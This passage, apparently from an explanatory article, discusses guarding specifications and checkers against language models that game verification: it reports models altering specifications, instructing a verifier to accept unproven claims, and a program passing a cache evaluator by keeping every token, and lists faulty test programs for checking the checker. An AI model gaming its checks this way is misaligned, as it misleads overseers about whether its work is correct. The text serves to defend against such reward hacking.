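The specification also needs protection from edits by the candidate program. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train language models to write verified programs. Their system extracts the specification from each submitted program and compares it with the original. A full proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial attempt between 0 and 1. A program with an altered specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that tells the verifier to accept a claim without proof scores −2 or less. DafnyPro removes the added annotations and requires the remaining code to match the original exactly. In a search for bounded programs, the user could keep D and the declared bounds in a file that candidates cannot edit, and confirm that the deployed program is the one the checker analysed.

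Protecting a specification from changes also preserves its omissions. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, a language model had to repair real software projects, write a separate program that modelled the required behaviour, and prove that program correct. After training, 88.1% of the proofs succeeded with the specification intact, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the projects' withheld tests. The verifier checked only the separate program, so a repair could fail even when the specification was adequate.

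The checker and evaluator need tests of their own. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for faults in a checker before training a model against it. A user can do this with deliberately faulty programs:

| Faulty program | Check that should reject it |
|---|---|
| Exceeds the upper bound slightly for one input in D | Output bounds |
| Returns NaN or no value | Valid return value |
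| Always returns the same permitted number | Responsiveness |
| Returns every item when asked to choose a few | Length of the output |
| Widens its own declared bounds | Comparison with the original specification |

Testing the cache evaluator with a program that keeps every token would have exposed the gap before the search began. An evaluator that passes a set of such tests may still have faults that nobody thought to test for. Poudel and colleagues now require programs that choose individual tokens to return exactly the permitted number of distinct, valid positions, and they treat any violation as invalid output instead of poor performance. For programs that keep whole blocks of tokens, the number of tokens kept still depends on the code that selects the blocks.

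Independent evaluation, which scores the final program on tests that the search never used, preferably written by someone else, can find problems that none of these checks cover. Among the compression methods Poudel and colleagues compared, their best program scored highest on retrieval tasks when discarding at least 75% of the tokens. But on questions about long documents, it scored 0.187, while an existing method scored 0.264. Independent tests still sample only some inputs, and they stop being independent once researchers use the results to choose between programs or guide another search.
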